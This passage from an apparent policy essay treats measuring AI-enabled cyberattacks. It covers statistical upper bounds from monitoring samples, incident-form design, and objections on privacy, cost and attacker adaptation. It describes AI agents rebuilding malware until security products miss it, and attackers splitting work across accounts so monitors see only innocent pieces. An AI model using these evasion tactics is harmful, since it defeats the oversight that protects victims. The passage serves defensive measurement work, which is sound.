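With these in place, a developer could publish a meaningful count of zero. Suppose it screens two million randomly chosen agent sessions over three months, finds no break-ins, and catches 60 of 100 planted ones. The upper bound on the rate is then 3/(2,000,000 × 0.6), or 2.5 per million sessions. If the service ran a billion sessions in that time, as many as 2,500 could have been break-ins. Screening all billion sessions with the same detector would lower that limit to about three, by the earlier formula. A large company that samples only a small share of its traffic therefore can't offer much reassurance about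 rare attacks, even if it reports its figures honestly.

Finally, police, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins should add an AI field to their incident forms. The field should offer "yes", "no" and "unknown", because a blank "AI used" box could mean that the investigator found no AI or never checked. The form should also ask for the evidence, since a recovered prompt is much stronger evidence than a victim's impression that an email sounded artificial. Over time, the share of "unknown" answers would show how much of the problem the statistics cover.

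### Objections

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping more data. Conversations with AI models can contain medical questions, trade secrets and personal messages, and a large archive of them would attract thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues raise similar concerns about incident reports, which could leak data or draw attacks on the reporting system. Keeping only summary statistics would be safer, but it would prevent most retrospective searches, because nobody knows which details future signatures will depend on.

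A company could instead keep a small random sample under strict access rules. If it stored 1 percent of conversations, it would have an 87 percent chance of keeping at least one from a campaign of 200 conversations, but only an 18 percent chance for a campaign of 20. If attackers split up their work, analysts may learn nothing from one innocent-looking piece. Storing every conversation from 1 percent of accounts would preserve the context but miss 97 percent of campaigns that used three accounts. Storing conversations from suspicious accounts for longer would also help, as long as analysts keep them separate from the random sample when calculating rates.

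Cost is less of an obstacle, although people have to review the flags. If a detector wrongly flags one session in 100,000, a billion sessions produce 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one person's work. A leading AI company can afford that, but a small security firm or a public wiki would have to rely on samples or outside funding.

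Attackers could also learn from whatever the monitors publish. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Such a group might soon evade a published signature. But developers can publish counts and error rates without publishing the signature. To prove later that they did not change the detector, they can publish its hash on the day they freeze it and let an outside auditor inspect it. Even the error rates might help attackers a little, so delaying their publication by some months could be sensible.

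Developers cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders see less as AI systems move from cloud services to local machines. If criminals also moved to local models, developers' counts of misuse could fall while attacks increased. Misuse can also appear under an innocent customer's account, as it would have in one of Anthropic's cases, where an attacker used a victim's key to a model for about three weeks. Measurements on the victims' side, such as honeypots, email archives and incident forms, work wherever the model runs. They are weaker at showing that AI was involved, so both kinds of measurement are necessary.

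During a break-in, stopping the attack matters more than measuring it, so a hospital with an AI agent in its network should remove the agent before anyone tries to date the attack. But a developer can block an account and keep its records, which help show whether the block worked. Without a baseline rate from before a new safeguard, the developer cannot tell whether attackers gave up, switched to another model or learned to avoid detection.
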